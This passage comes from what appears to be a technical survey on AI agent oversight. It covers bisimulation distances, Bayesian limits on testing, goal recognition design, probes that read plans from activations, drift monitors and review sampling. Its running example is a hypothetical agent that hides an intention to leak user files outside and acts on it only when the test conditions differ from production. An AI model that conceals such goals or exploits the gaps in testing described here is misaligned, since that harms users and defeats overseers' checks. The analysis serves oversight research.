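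A tester who can save and restore the agent's complete state avoids this problem by running every test from the same starting point. This is often possible with software, but not if part of the agent's memory is stored on a provider's servers or the first test changed something outside the saved copy. Restoring the state also doesn't help the tester distinguish states that respond identically to every test.

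Moore's work also bounds the length of tests. If a machine has $n$ states, fewer than $n$ inputs are enough to separate any two distinguishable ones. This follows from grouping the states by their immediate output, then splitting the groups with each added input. Every useful round creates at least one new group, and there can't be more than $n$ groups. For a completely unknown machine, no finite test is enough, because a larger machine could give the same answers throughout the test and a different one next. An agent with a long history has so many possible states that the bound offers little practical help.

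O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, applies the same idea in reverse, asking what a language model can learn about the program that runs it. Two states of that program are indistinguishable to the model if, after every finite sequence of replies, the model receives the same prompt from both or both runs have ended in the same way. O'Connor proves that this holds when a larger program contains an exact working copy of a smaller one. A test environment that reproduces every prompt exactly therefore gives the model no basis for behaving differently in the test, though real test environments are seldom that exact. An overseer of the model has to reverse these roles, treating prompts as inputs and the model's actions as outputs.

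Probability theory sets a further limit, which also applies when the states are distinguishable but the test is badly chosen. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the hypotheses "state D" and "state A" after evidence $e$:

$$\frac{P(D \mid e)}{P(A \mid e)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(e \mid D)}{P(e \mid A)}$$

If the evidence is equally likely under both hypotheses, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose the overseer starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the state is D. The agent then runs 100 times from restored copies, and each time the upload service stays offline and the agent stops. This result is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the odds are still 1 to 99, and a million such runs wouldn't change them. A single run with the service online would show whether the state is D. If nobody recorded whether the service was online, the 100 runs without a leak lower the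 probability of D from 1% to about 0.4%, because each run from D had some chance of ending in a leak.

People and language models may not follow this rule when they read a long, uneventful log. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) argue in *Belief-State Engine* that language-model agents commit to one explanation too early when feedback is ambiguous. They have a separate program do the Bayesian update and give the language model only the current probabilities, not the log. They also prove that the update keeps two hidden states equally likely if both arise with the same probabilities and produce the same observations. They call such states bisimilar, although bisimulation normally compares what follows two states, not what leads to them. An overseer who uses a language model to judge intentions could track the hypotheses in a similar way, if someone can list them and estimate what each predicts.

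### How many goals fit one behavior

Listing the hypotheses is difficult because one pattern of behavior is compatible with very many goals. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly how many if we describe a goal as a reward function. The paper assumes unlimited data, so the ambiguity is not due to small samples.

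One source of ambiguity is *potential shaping*. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This amount is the same whatever the agent does, so the best policy doesn't change.

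An optimal policy is compatible with even more intentions, because it shows which action is best but not by how much. Suppose stopping after the deletion is worth 0 to two agents, while sending the copy outside is worth −0.01 to one and −100 to the other, so both always stop. If someone offers a reward of 1 for sending, the first agent sends and the second still stops.

A policy with some randomness can reveal more. Skalse and colleagues consider agents that choose worse actions less often the worse they are, according to the formula

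$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta A(s,a)}$$

where $A(s,a)$ is how much better or worse action $a$ is than the best one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent prefers good actions. With $\beta=1$ and only these two actions available, an agent that loses 0.01 by sending would send almost half the time. One that loses 5 would send in 0.7% of cases. Potential shaping still leaves the policy unchanged, and an overseer can use the formula only if the agent's randomness really follows it. Skalse and colleagues point out that such assumptions are unlikely to hold perfectly.

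For an overseer, the most worrying result concerns a change of environment. Suppose a test environment always blocks uploads, so no copy the agent sends is ever delivered. Any value for the reward for delivery then fits the test data, because delivery never happens there. In production, uploads go through, and the reward for delivery may decide what the agent does. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that depend on the next state. Wherever the transition probabilities differ between the two environments, the expected reward in the new one can be anything, even if the inferred reward fits the old one perfectly.

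They suggest that data from several environments would reduce the ambiguity. Ward and colleagues' interventions provide such data on a small scale, since each one creates a slightly different environment. For the upload example, the useful variation is a harmless dummy recipient that really accepts the file.

### Designing tasks so that goals show sooner

An overseer can also change the task so that different goals lead to different actions early on. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) measures the need for such a change by *worst-case distinctiveness*, the greatest total action cost an agent can incur before an observer can be sure of its goal. If every action costs 1, this is the greatest number of actions the agent can take before that point.

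In their example, passengers enter an airport hall and walk to either the domestic or the international gates. On a shortest route, a passenger can take four steps before turning left or right, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. One well-placed barrier lowers it to 0 without making either route longer. If passengers may take up to two unnecessary steps, the measure rises to 6 and the single barrier no longer helps, but three barriers bring it back to 0. Gaps in sensor coverage can also delay recognition. With one barrier and some sensors missing, a passenger can take one step unrecognized, and an extra sensor prevents this.

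Counting from the confirmation screen, the worst-case distinctiveness for A and C is 1, because the agent deletes the files in both before its actions differ. If the overseer requires the agent to request any upload before it deletes anything, an agent that plans to send the copy has to ask first, and the worst-case distinctiveness drops to 0. In D, the rule removes the opportunity to send the copy, because an agent that hasn't asked before the deletion can't send it when the service returns.

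The method requires a complete list of possible goals and a predictable environment. Keren and colleagues also focus on agents that don't adjust their behavior to the observer, although the allowance for extra steps covers an agent that starts toward a different goal. If an agent might request uploads it doesn't need, or hide one request among many, the overseer would have to allow for more extra steps and expect a weaker guarantee.

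### Making the goal part of the state

If the overseer does know the goal, the simplest way to separate A from C is to record it. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines bisimulation for pairs of a state $s$ and a goal $g$. The reward is 1 when an action reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, and the policy depends on both the state and the goal. The distance between two pairs is the on-policy bisimulation distance, with pairs in place of states.

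On the deletion screen with a backup, an agent could have the goal "files deleted" or the goal "copy delivered outside". If the session ends after two actions and the agent is rewarded only once for reaching its goal, the first goal gives rewards of 1 and 0, and the second gives 0 and 1. The distance is $1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$. If the signal is harm instead of reward, the distance is 0.9, since only the second goal leads to harm. The value guarantee also holds for these pairs.

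Adding the goal doesn't always distinguish agents with different goals. The agent that wanted space and the agent that wanted the complaint gone both succeed with one deletion, so their rewards match at every step and their on-policy distance is zero. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues want this result because they group tasks that call for the same skill, such as dicing a carrot and dicing a radish. The version that compares all actions separates the two goals if some other action achieves only one of them, such as compressing the file, which frees space but leaves the complaint in place.

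*Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban, 2026) replaces the difference in rewards with the difference in actions. The actions are taken from recorded data, which need not come from a good policy. The embedding places pairs of state and goal close together when they involve similar sequences of actions, which helps simulated robots transfer skills to unfamiliar mazes. But as with policy similarity, two goals that produce the same actions are at distance zero even if one does more harm.

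A related idea in the 2022 work could be more useful. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues train a second encoder $\psi$ so that subtracting a state's embedding from the goal's embedding gives the embedding $\phi$ of the task:

$$\psi(g) - \psi(s) = \phi(s,g)$$

A robot can then receive an example of a task in one scene and work out the corresponding goal in another. In simulated scenes with drawers and a button, it succeeded in 40% of such attempts, against 28% for the best alternative. With videos playing in the background, the figures were 30% and 15%. The method did not always do best when the robot received the true goal image instead of an example. With the button and no videos, a standard image encoder reached 52% and the method reached 44%. An overseer could subtract the start of a finished session from its end and check whether the result looks more like "cleaned a folder" or "exported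 data". That would help in reviewing past sessions but would come too late to stop the export.

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues acknowledge that the number of steps affects the distance, so small delays can cause false splits here too. A more basic problem is that someone has to supply the goal. When the intention is hidden, the overseer can only assign probabilities to different goals, and must base them on the kinds of evidence discussed above or on evidence from inside the agent.

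### Reading plans from activations

States that behave alike under every test so far may still differ in the agent's activations. The case for checking activations is strongest when the agent plans ahead, because the plan then exists before the agent acts on it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) reports such plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Nobody had given the network a model of the game or a planning procedure.

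Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicts whether the agent will step onto it again, and from which direction. Another predicts whether the agent will push a box off it, and which way. These probes did far better than probes that received only the board, so the activations contain information about the agent's future moves that isn't easy to read from the board. The predicted moves usually formed routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to wait five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the network used the time to improve its plan.

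A plan that a probe can read might not affect the agent's actions, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's own vectors to the activations to mark the short route as unused and the long route as the one to take. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with adding random vectors of similar size.

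| Layer of the network | Agent's own route: probe vectors | Agent's own route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy alone, and the effect is far more reliable than the one Allchin got by editing the task state in an agent's activations. Random vectors also made the agent take the long route fairly often, so a test like this needs a comparison.

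If an agent in state C has already planned to send the copy when it confirms the deletion, a probe might reveal the plan one step before the leak. State D is harder because the agent can respond to the upload service when it comes back without having prepared anything, whereas a Sokoban player needs its plan to choose the next move. Until the service returns, the disposition to do so may exist only in the network's weights and whatever in the history or memory makes D different from A. A probe for planned actions could therefore correctly find no plan to send anything.

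Getting enough training data is another obstacle. Bush and colleagues used 3,000 episodes and labeled the activations by what the agent did later. The same number of sessions from D would contain only about 30 leaks, and a tester who could produce more leaks by setting the event would already know what to look for. Sokoban is also unusually convenient because the network stores information about each square at a matching position. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a second type of network and a second game, but they leave open whether agents generally learn to plan.

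Testing whether such methods work for hidden goals in language models requires cases with a known answer. One team can train two agents that behave alike in ordinary use but give only one of them an extra goal. A second team can then try to tell which agent has the extra goal without knowing what it is. The test is most informative if some testers see only the agents' behavior and others can also examine the activations, because comparing their results shows whether access to the activations helped.

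### If an intention never affects behavior

One can object that much of this effort is unnecessary. If an intention never changes what the agent does, it causes no harm, so two states that differ only in such an intention need the same oversight, and separating them would be a false split.

Suppose two states of the world are the same in every respect that affects harm, and the agent responds to every possible input in the same way from both. The same harms are then equally likely from both, so no criterion based on harm gives a reason to treat them differently. A and D could share a group if someone permanently removed the upload service and every other way out. Questions of blame might remain, but the oversight level concerns what may happen next.

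However, an overseer can't observe that an agent never does something, only how one version of it behaves in a finite set of tests. If 100 independent runs contain no leak, the overseer can be 95% confident only that the leak rate is below about 3% under the conditions of those runs. The two CoinRun agents would also have looked the same as long as every coin was at the end of the level.

The policy can also change. The agent that loses 0.01 by sending the copy and the agent that loses 100 respond identically to every input today, even if the tester restores the upload service. Further training that happens to reward sharing files could make the first agent leak, but not the second. An overseer who merges two states because they passed the same tests should therefore record which inputs and which version of the agent the tests covered, and test again when the agent gets new training, a new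 tool or access to a new system.

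## Setting oversight levels from the distances

If two states are in one group, the overseer must check both equally closely. To decide whether that is acceptable, the overseer needs to know how much expected harm justifies a check and how much the harm may vary within a group.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose it costs 1 to hold a step for review, counting the reviewer's time and the agent's wait, and a harm that nobody stops costs 200. If the step leads to harm with probability $p$, letting it through costs $200p$ on average. Skipping the review pays only if

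$$200p < 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < 0.005$$

or 0.5%. If the harm signal is 1 for each such harm, this is a cutoff of 0.005 on expected harm.

The calculation assumes that a review stops every harm. If it stops only a share $q$ of them, the cutoff rises to $0.005/q$. In the invoice study by Hossain and colleagues, participants who saw the full log stopped 67.5% of the unsafe requests, which would put the cutoff at 0.74%. Unreliable reviews are justified in fewer cases, but improving them is usually better than reviewing less often.

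Discounting gives later harms less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, even a certain harm 51 steps away falls below the cutoff of 0.005, so the overseer would let the agent proceed toward it unchecked. If the harm has a severity of 200 no matter when it happens, the overseer should add up the harm over all the steps the decision covers, without discounting.

The expected loss from reviewing half of a group's steps is exactly halfway between the losses from reviewing none and reviewing all. An overseer who knows the harm rate can therefore do at least as well by choosing the better of those two extremes. Sampling is useful because overseers rarely know the rate and have to measure it.

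### How much the members of a group may differ

The value guarantee for on-policy bisimulation limits how far the expected harms of two states can differ. Call the largest distance between any two members of a group its *diameter*, $D$. If the overseer has measured the expected harm of one member $t$, then every other member $s$ satisfies

$$V^{\pi}(s) \le V^{\pi}(t) + D$$

If one member of a group has a measured harm of 0.001 and the group's diameter is 0.1, another member could have an expected harm of 0.101. Each time that member was let through, the expected loss would equal that of about 20 reviews. To keep every member below the cutoff, the diameter can be at most 0.004. A tolerance of 0.1 is therefore far too loose for this decision, even though the scale runs to 10. Learned distances are unlikely to be accurate to 0.004, so it makes more sense to use them to propose groups and then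 measure the harm in each group directly.

Policy similarity gives no such limit on harm, so an overseer can use it to split groups but not to justify merging them.

The cautious rule is to give each group the oversight level that its riskiest member needs. This can lead to many unnecessary reviews. Take a group of 100 states, of which 99 are harmless and one leads to harm 10% of the time. If each state occurs once, the expected loss is 20 if the overseer lets everything through, 100 if it reviews everything, and 1 if it reviews only the risky state. Splitting the group is therefore best if the overseer can identify the risky state.

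If that isn't possible, the average harm favors letting everything through, but this average depends on how often each state occurs. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* points out that the mix of states within a group shifts whenever the agent's policy changes. If the risky state came to make up 10% of the group's steps, letting the steps through would be twice as bad as reviewing them. An attacker who can steer the agent toward that state could cause the same shift. The worst-member rule does worse in ordinary conditions but still holds when the mix changes.

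### Chains of similar states

A rule such as "merge states within 0.1 of each other" doesn't define groups, because closeness is not transitive. Suppose 13 states lie in a row, each 0.08 from the next. Each state is within 0.1 of its neighbors, but the first and third are 0.16 apart. The groups therefore depend on how the overseer combines close pairs. Merging every close pair would put all 13 states in one group, even if expected harm rises from 0 at the first state to 0.96 at the last.

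| Grouping rule | Groups | Largest difference in harm within a group |
|---|---|---|
| link every pair within 0.1, and group whatever is connected | 1 | 0.96 |
| pick centers, and add states within 0.1 of a center | 5 | 0.16 |
| require every pair in a group to be within 0.1 | 7 | 0.08 |

Linking assigns the same oversight level to a harmless state and an almost certainly harmful one. The center rule guarantees a diameter of at most 0.2, and the last rule at most 0.1. Both rules must cut the chain somewhere, so they separate some neighbors that are only 0.08 apart. These false splits are usually less serious than the false merges that linking allows.

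*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that similarity between whole groupings, rather than single states, is not transitive either if two groupings count as similar when their action values are close. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) compares several approximate versions of bisimulation for Markov chains, which are decision processes without choices. In the versions closest to the original definition, tolerances add up from one comparison to the next, so these versions don't produce groups. The transitive versions do, but some can separate systems that are exactly bisimilar, and deciding whether two systems are equivalent under them is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case. An overseer doesn't need the coarsest possible grouping, so a simple procedure that adds a state to a group only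 if it is close to every member is good enough.

Abel and colleagues use groups of this bounded kind, in which all members have action values within $\varepsilon$ of each other. They prove that planning with the groups loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in value. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 20, but total value can't exceed 10, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.05. An overseer needs this stronger condition when using the groups to plan a series of interventions, because errors then accumulate over the steps.

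*Action-Conditioned Bisimulation for GUI Agent Memory* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a web-browsing agent that uses linking to pool its memory of equivalent pages. For each action the agent has tried on both pages in a pair, the method compares how often the action led to success, failure or progress, and which groups of pages it led to. The distance between the pages is the largest difference over these shared actions. The method then links every pair within 0.30 and groups pages that are connected by a chain of links. Two pages in the same group can therefore differ by more than 0.30. Pages with no shared action, which the method doesn't merge directly, can also end up in the same group through a third page. Later rounds only enlarge the groups, so they can't undo such a merge.

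The memory still raised success on ten web-navigation tasks, from 72.3% without it to 78.2% with it, whereas merging pages by appearance gave 70.8%. The appearance rule merged fewer pages, so it failed by merging the wrong ones, such as two tabs that look alike but open different content. This is direct evidence that comparing consequences can separate look-alike states better than comparing observations, though it comes from a single run with an 8-billion-parameter model. A false merge here makes the agent click the wrong thing, so the results don't show that linking is safe enough for oversight.

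### Distances that jump

Small errors in estimated probabilities can also make a group unsafe. For example, an agent might retry a command forever and leak a file with probability $p$ on each attempt. Even if $p$ is only one in a million, the agent is certain to leak the file eventually. Without discounting, the distance between this state and one that can't leak therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as $p$ is above zero.

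Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, give an example in which a distance of 0.05 jumps to 1, and warn against merging states when their probabilities are only estimates. They also provide an efficient test to identify which distances can jump. In versions of one benchmark system with 89 to 173 states, only 8% to 35% of state pairs were safe from jumps, while in seven other benchmarks all pairs were safe.

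Discounting prevents these jumps. With a factor of 0.9, the expected harm in the retry example is about 0.00001. But it also hides late harms, as the 51-step example shows. Limiting session length avoids both problems, because an agent that can retry at most 1,000 times has about a 0.1% chance of leaking.

### How many clean reviews are enough

To measure a group's harm rate, the overseer can review a random sample of its steps and trace what followed. If $n$ independent reviews find no harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate is the $p$ that solves

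$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For 300 clean reviews, the limit is about 1%, twice the 0.5% cutoff, which is too high to justify skipping the rest. Lowering the limit to 0.5% takes 598 clean reviews. An overseer who wants to allow for one harm in the sample needs about 950 reviews.

The overseer can do these reviews as approvals before each action, which protects against harm while the evidence accumulates. If the group was already under full review, the audit adds no reviews. But a group that comes up 50 times a month would take about a year to reach 598 reviews, so rare groups will mostly stay under approval.

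A group can also fail the audit by bad luck. A group with a true harm rate of 0.1%, well below the cutoff, has only a 55% chance of 598 clean reviews. Auditing many groups also makes it more likely that at least one passes with a harm rate above the cutoff. To be 95% sure that none of 20 groups does, the overseer needs about 1,200 clean reviews for each.

A clean review is weaker evidence when reviewers miss some harms. At the 67.5% detection rate from the invoice study, the overseer needs about 890 clean reviews instead of 598.

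Even a large random sample only estimates the average harm in a group, and the worst member may cause much more. If one step in a thousand belongs to a state that always causes harm, 598 random reviews have a 55% chance of missing it. The worst member's harm can exceed the average by at most the diameter, so the overseer could keep every member below 0.5% by aiming for an average below 0.25% and a diameter below 0.0025. Because a diameter that small is hard to establish, separately sampling the parts of a group that look most unusual is also worthwhile.

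### When to measure again

Retraining changes the agent's policy, so the overseer has to redo the on-policy distances, the harm estimates and the audits. All-actions distances stay the same, because they depend only on what the actions do. If states are grouped by their activations, as in *BiPACE*, retraining can also move a history to a different group even though the grouping rule hasn't changed.

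New tools and permissions change both kinds of distance. If an agent has no way to send data out, reading customer records may be as harmless as reading test data. Once it can send email, the two states may need different levels of oversight. Changes outside the agent also matter. If someone switches off the nightly backup, states like A become states like B.

Behavior can also drift without any of these events, for example because the agent's memory fills up or users bring it different tasks. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, argues that rule checks on single actions can't detect this drift. If two sessions break no rule but only one is typical of the approved agent, the rule checker returns "no violation" for both, so nothing computed from its output can distinguish them. This follows almost directly from assuming that the checker looks at actions one at a time. Fernandez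 considers the assumption true of every practical system, but it doesn't hold for a rule like "no deletion until someone has verified the backup", which depends on the order of events.

Fernandez's remedy, the Invariant Measurement Layer, records the agent's behavior over its first 50 steps and never updates this reference. It then computes a drift score:

$$\hat D = 0.40\,D_t + 0.35\,D_c + 0.25\,D_l$$

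$D_t$ measures how far the agent's mix of tools has moved from the reference. $D_c$ is the average risk rating of the tools it uses, and $D_l$ measures the change in how many times in a row it passes tasks to other agents. In three simulations, drift began at step 50, and the score crossed the alarm threshold of 0.20 at steps 130, 256 and 258. The rule checker raised no alarms.

This is weak evidence that the score would work in practice. The simulated agent's six tools did not include the two forbidden ones, and the limit on delegation was twice the depth the agent reached, so the rule checker could never have raised an alarm. Fernandez reports no false-alarm rate, although one stretch before the drift scored 0.154 and a stretch after it scored only 0.217. Detection took 80 to 208 steps. A test on a live workflow raised an alarm within 9 steps of the shift, but it used a different threshold.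 The test in a real agent framework replaced the language model with a program that chose tools from preset probabilities.

The fixed reference is still a good idea. A comparison method with a rolling reference adapted to the new behavior, and its score for tool drift fell from 0.388 to 0.270. However, a score based on tool frequencies would barely change after a single harmful upload with a tool the agent uses every day. It could also trigger a false alarm when a new project requires more file edits. An overseer can add a more specific test by keeping a fixed set of past histories and checking whether the agent's action probabilities after those histories have changed.

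Continued random review provides a further check, but it is slow. If the overseer reviews 5% of steps and the harm rate rises to 2%, the agent must take about 3,000 steps before the overseer has a 95% chance of having reviewed at least one harmful step.

### Related uses in monitoring and verification

No study appears to have used any of these distances to set oversight levels for AI agents. The closest studies either monitor agents without comparing states or compare states for another purpose.

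*The Informational Cost of Agency* (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026) tests a monitor that measures how well an agent's observations and actions predict what happens next. In 168 trials on 21 trained agents controlling a simulated running robot, it detected 89.3% of the disturbances introduced, compared with 44.0% for a monitor that used only the reward. Its median delay was 42 time windows, compared with 184 for the reward monitor. But it raised an alarm when any of four measures deviated from normal by three standard deviations, while the reward monitor had only one measure. If the measures and windows were independent and normally distributed, four measures would produce a false alarm within 42 windows about 37% of the time. The windows overlap, so the true rate is probably lower, but a fair comparison would still need both monitors' false-alarm rates.

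Abichandani and colleagues' consistency score would suit a monitor because it is available at every turn, but they used it for training, not to decide which steps to review. They also warn that it may need retraining in a new domain.

Safety *shields*, which restrict a learning agent to actions that satisfy a safety rule, come closer to assigning levels. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) computes a shield in advance from the rule and a simplified model of the environment. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups the states of an unknown system into cells and proves that a policy that obeys the resulting shield is also safe in the real system. Each cell in effect has one list of permitted actions, much as an oversight group has one level. The proof assumes that the cells are a valid abstraction of the real system, which an overseer with learned distances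 can't take for granted.

Engineers also use approximate bisimulation to verify that a simplified system behaves like the original. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (2026) describes such relations as common tools in verification and mentions a special version for designing controllers. *HpC* (2025) discusses a version with two tolerances, one for differences in observations and one for differences in timing, which researchers have used to check program code against the physical model it came from. A timing tolerance could also help overseers. If it allowed a one-step delay, the metric would no longer separate two sessions that differ only because one reread a file.

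*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) proves that the average difference in value between a system and its learned, simplified model is at most $\gamma L/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $L$ is the average error in the model's transitions. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $L$ is 0.01, the bound is 0.09, which is 18 times the cutoff of 0.005. The average is over the states the agent usually visits, so the error could be much larger in a rare, dangerous state.

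### The verdicts for A, B, C and D

The table uses a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9 for the deletion example. State D, where the leak depends on the upload service coming back, has an expected harm of 0.009. Letting it through would therefore cause an average loss of 1.8, so a review is worthwhile even though D's distance from A is within the tolerance.

Lowering the tolerance to 0.004 would separate A from D under the three criteria that follow the agent's policy, and B from C under value difference. Policy similarity would still merge A with B, and all-actions bisimulation would still merge A with C and D. The last column is therefore based on the distances, the expected harm, and which action causes that harm.

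| Pair | On-policy bisimulation with harm | All-actions bisimulation with harm | Policy similarity | Value difference | Resulting oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | separate (1) | separate (1.9) | merge (0) | separate (1) | log the deletion in A; require approval before it in B |
| A–C | separate (0.9) | merge (0) | separate (0.9) | separate (0.9) | log the deletion in both; require approval before the upload in C |
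| B–C | separate (1.9) | separate (1.9) | separate (0.9) | merge (0.1) | require approval in both, before the deletion in B and before the upload in C |
| A–D | merge (0.009) | merge (0) | merge (0.009) | merge (0.009) | log the deletion in both; require approval for any upload in D |
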